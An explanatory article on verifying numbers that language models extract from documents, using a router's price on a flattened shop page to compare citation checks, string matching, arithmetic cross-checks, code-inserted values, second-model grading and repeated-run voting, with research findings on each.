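Custom blocks work better than sentences for a flattened shop page. A developer could make $249, $199 and "Wi-Fi extender $89" separate blocks and record which ones a browser would show as crossed out. If the model cites the crossed-out $249 block, code can check the record and reject the answer.

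The model still generates the value itself, so it could write $179 but cite the block that contains $199. Code should therefore check that the value appears in the cited block, which is a stricter test than searching the whole page.

For extracting several values, Anthropic recommends asking for one line per field, such as "price: $199", because a request for only JSON may produce few citations or none. The developer still has to check that every field has a value and a citation, since the software guarantees neither. The citations feature also can't cite images, such as a screenshot showing a price. It slightly increases the input the developer pays for, but the quoted text doesn't count as output.

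### Whether the citation shows where the answer came from

A citation can support an answer that the model didn't get from the cited source. Suppose a model learned in training that the router costs $199, then cites the page because it shows the same price. If the shop later cuts the price to $189, the model may still answer $199.

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped cause the model to make it. This is a stricter requirement than faithfulness for an answer, which requires only that the context support the answer.

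Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 2024 model designed for RAG. After the model had answered questions with citations, they took short cited phrases such as "Emperor Penguin", added them to the end of other documents and asked the questions again. The bare phrase gives no information, so a model that cites it is probably just matching words. Command R+ cited the altered document 12% of the time when it was a random one, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. The test assumes that adding the phrase doesn't change how the model finds its answer, which they did not verify.

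van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found a similar shortcut inside Llama-3.1-8B. They ran each question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, then copied internal states between the two runs. The decision to cite relied heavily on whether the same name appeared in the document and the question. The model's state at the answer itself was not among the strongest influences. If other models work this way, a page about last year's router could attract a citation just by sharing the router's name.

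*ProvenAI* (2026) tests where an answer came from by removing the source and asking again. If the model still answers $199 without the router's page, it may have relied on memory. But if two pages give the price, removing only one may not change the answer, even if the model used that page.

For a shopper, whether the cited text supports the answer matters more than where the model got it. A citation can correctly show where the model got a wrong answer, as when the model reads a crossed-out price of $249, answers $249 and cites that price. Here, knowing the source of the answer mainly helps a developer see what went wrong.

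### Five checks on the router's price

Each of the five wrong answers from the router page fails at least one simple check:

- The number appears on the page.
- The page presents it as an amount of money.
- It belongs to the router.
- It is the current price.
- It falls within a plausible range, here $50 to $500.

In the table, a dash means that the number isn't on the page, so the check has nothing to examine.

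| Wrong answer | On the page | Right type | Right item | Current | In range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $89, the extender's price | Passes | Passes | Caught | Passes | Passes |
| $249, the old price | Passes | Passes | Passes | Caught | Passes |
| $2.49, the firmware version | Passes | Caught | Passes | Passes | Caught |
| $160, from a subtraction | Caught | – | – | – | Passes |
| $179, invented | Caught | – | – | – | Passes |

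Both $89 and $249 pass a quotation check because the model copied them accurately. Only the item check catches $89, and only the date check catches $249. If the page has lost its labels, the item and date checks should return "unknown" instead of a pass.

The type check has to look at the page rather than the answer, because the model added the dollar sign in "$2.49".

The search for the number can also accept a wrong value if it matches too loosely. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) describes a system that extracts measurements of solar cells from papers and removes any value it can't find in the original PDF. The system allows for rounding and changes of unit, so an extracted 0.548 volts matches "548" millivolts in the paper. If a shop's check allowed for conversion between dollars and cents, it would match an extracted $2.49 to the "249" in the router's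 old price.

An invented price can also match one on the page by chance. If a catalogue page contains 100 different whole-dollar amounts from $1 to $500, a whole-dollar price picked at random from that range has a one in five chance of being on the page.

The plausible range could be narrower, for instance within 30% of the last recorded price. If that price was $199, the range would be about $139 to $259, so the check would flag $89 but still accept $249, $160 and $179. It would also flag a genuine half-price sale.

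### Checking numbers against each other

Arithmetic can help show whether several values belong together. The solar cell system uses the formula

efficiency (%) = current density × voltage × fill factor (%) / 100

For example, a cell with a current density of 24, a voltage of 1.1 and a fill factor of 80% has an efficiency of about 21.1%. If the model takes a fill factor of 75% from another cell in the same paper, the formula gives 19.8%. The system discards an entry if the calculated and reported efficiencies differ by more than 0.2 percentage points, so it would catch this mistake.

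Of the entries the system extracted, 99.6% satisfied the formula, compared with 82.2% in an older database compiled by hand. The system had already discarded entries that failed, and some of the older entries were averages over several cells, which needn't fit the formula, so the difference doesn't show that the model was more accurate.

Other documents allow similar checks. *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs* (2025) checks that columns in government accounts add up to the reported totals. Cavero and colleagues proposed a warning for subscription pages whose annual and monthly prices don't agree, though they hadn't built it.

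If the router's page includes "save $50", code can confirm that $249 − $50 = $199, which identifies $199 as the price after the discount. But this doesn't show that the numbers belong to the router. An extender reduced by $20 from $109 to $89 would pass the same check. The misleading total in Li's spreadsheet passed a similar one.

### Letting code insert the price

A shopping agent can avoid copying errors by not letting the model type prices. In Tripathi's agent, a tool fetches the current price, code writes it into the answer, and a validator blocks any price the model types itself.

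If the tool's data is right, this prevents the answers $2.49, $160 and $179. The model could still choose the extender's record and answer $89. If the record also has a field for the list price, the model could choose that and answer $249, so a shop might give the model access only to the current price. The tool also has to read the page correctly, so it needs the same checks.

Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, describes a related method where the model writes a number and attaches the ID of a record. The record contains the value, its unit, what it measures, and the date and the country or other entity it applies to. Code compares the number with the record and marks the number as verified only if they match. Numbers without an ID stay unmarked.

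The developer decides how closely the model's number must match the record. In one example, the record gave the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 5.69201612823412%, and the model wrote 5.69%. The rule required an exact match, so the system showed a warning. A rule that allowed rounding to two decimal places would have accepted the model's number.

The comparison takes almost no time, but it only shows that the number matches the chosen record. If the model answers "$249" and attaches the ID of the list price, the number gets a verified mark even if the question asked for a different price. Solatorio acknowledges that the method doesn't check the model's reasoning, and gives no measured error rates.

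When the data is already in a database, having a model read it adds an unnecessary source of error. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) compared values that GPT-5.4 read from text with values that code read from the underlying records. The two values differed in about 7% of 43,200 cases.

### Asking another model to check

A second model can judge things that are hard to write rules for, such as whether a price belongs to the router. In *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025), a grading model received a document and the values another model had extracted from it, and could correct them. Its values were correct 80.5% of the time, up from 73.3% for the extractor. On difficult cases, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 76.6%. These accuracy rates don't show what share of the errors the grader caught or how many correct values it changed to wrong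 ones.

A checking model can also approve a source that doesn't contain the claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) asked models whether the cited page of a court case supported a legal statement. In the hard examples, the researchers had replaced the right page with another from the same case. In about two-thirds of the errors the models missed, they said the page "expressly states" the point or used similar wording.

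A string search would have caught many of these. Some of the statements quoted the case word for word, and in 92% of the hard examples of this kind that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words weren't on the cited page. So it makes sense to run the string search first and use the second model for questions that code can't settle.

### Why repeated runs agree on a wrong price

Another common check is to ask the same question several times and trust an answer that keeps coming back. This helps with random errors, but a misleading page affects every run in the same way.

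If the flattened page gives "249" a logit of 5 and "199" a logit of 3, and no other answer is likely, the model answers $249 about 88% of the time. A majority vote over 15 answers then gives $249 more than 99.9% of the time. Repetition makes the wrong answer look more certain because every run uses the same context and logits, and only the random choice of token differs.

Systems often make that choice less random by dividing the logits by a sampling temperature below 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the gap between the two logits doubles, and the chance of $249 rises to 98%. All 15 runs would then give the same wrong price about 76% of the time.

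*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that high agreement among GPT-4.1's answers was a poor guide to their accuracy. The 2025 model answered difficult science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the most common answer was wrong 48% of the time, close to the model's overall error rate of 52%. Agreement was more useful for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when it reasoned step by step, with an error rate of 28% for high-agreement answers and 42% overall. These questions are much harder than looking up a price, so the error rates themselves don't apply to that task.

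In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra runs. They measured detection with AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A detector based on disagreement scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on errors that didn't. The low scores are partly inevitable, since the researchers chose the repeated errors for their perfect agreement.

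As the models got larger, the errors that varied became much rarer, but the repeated ones did not. The models were small or medium-sized and answered from memory, so the results may differ when models extract values from a document.

Checking the value with another model helps if that model makes different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error in every run, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues built a detector that combines the internal states of the answering model and a second model. This raised the AUROC for detecting Llama-3.1-8B's repeated errors on science questions from 0.79 to 0.87. The method requires access to both models' internal states.

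Other tests found far more overlap in models' errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to share errors.

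The questions on Colombian law were multiple choice, which gives models fewer ways to disagree than open questions do. A shop page is probably closer to multiple choice, because it has only a few prices and the old one is an obvious candidate. A second model may help more if it gets different evidence, such as a screenshot that shows the crossed-out price, than if it gets the same flattened text.

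### Costs and what to do when a check fails

The right response to a failure depends on what the check can establish.

| Check | Cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Number is on the page | Almost nothing | Withhold the price |
| Right type | Almost nothing, once someone writes the rules | Withhold the price |
| Plausible range | Almost nothing, plus keeping the range up to date | Check again, since a large discount may be real |
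| Right item and current price | Keeping the page's layout, or opening it in a browser | Read the page again with its layout |
| Second model | Another reading of the page | Send the disagreement to a person or a stronger model |
| 15 repeated runs | Up to 15 times the original cost | Treat disagreement as a warning |

*Relational Deep Dive* (2025) follows a similar order. It trains small classifiers on values that people or other methods have labelled as right or wrong, then uses them to flag doubtful values. A group of stronger models re-examines the flagged values, and the system can pass the least certain cases to a person. This limits the expensive checks to a few values, but it misses any error that the classifiers don't flag.

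Simply asking the model to try again can replace an error that the string search caught with one that it misses. For example, if the search rejects $179, the model may then answer $249, which is also wrong but passes. A retry should therefore have to pass the item and date checks too. If the system still can't confirm a price, it should tell the shopper so and link to the product's page.
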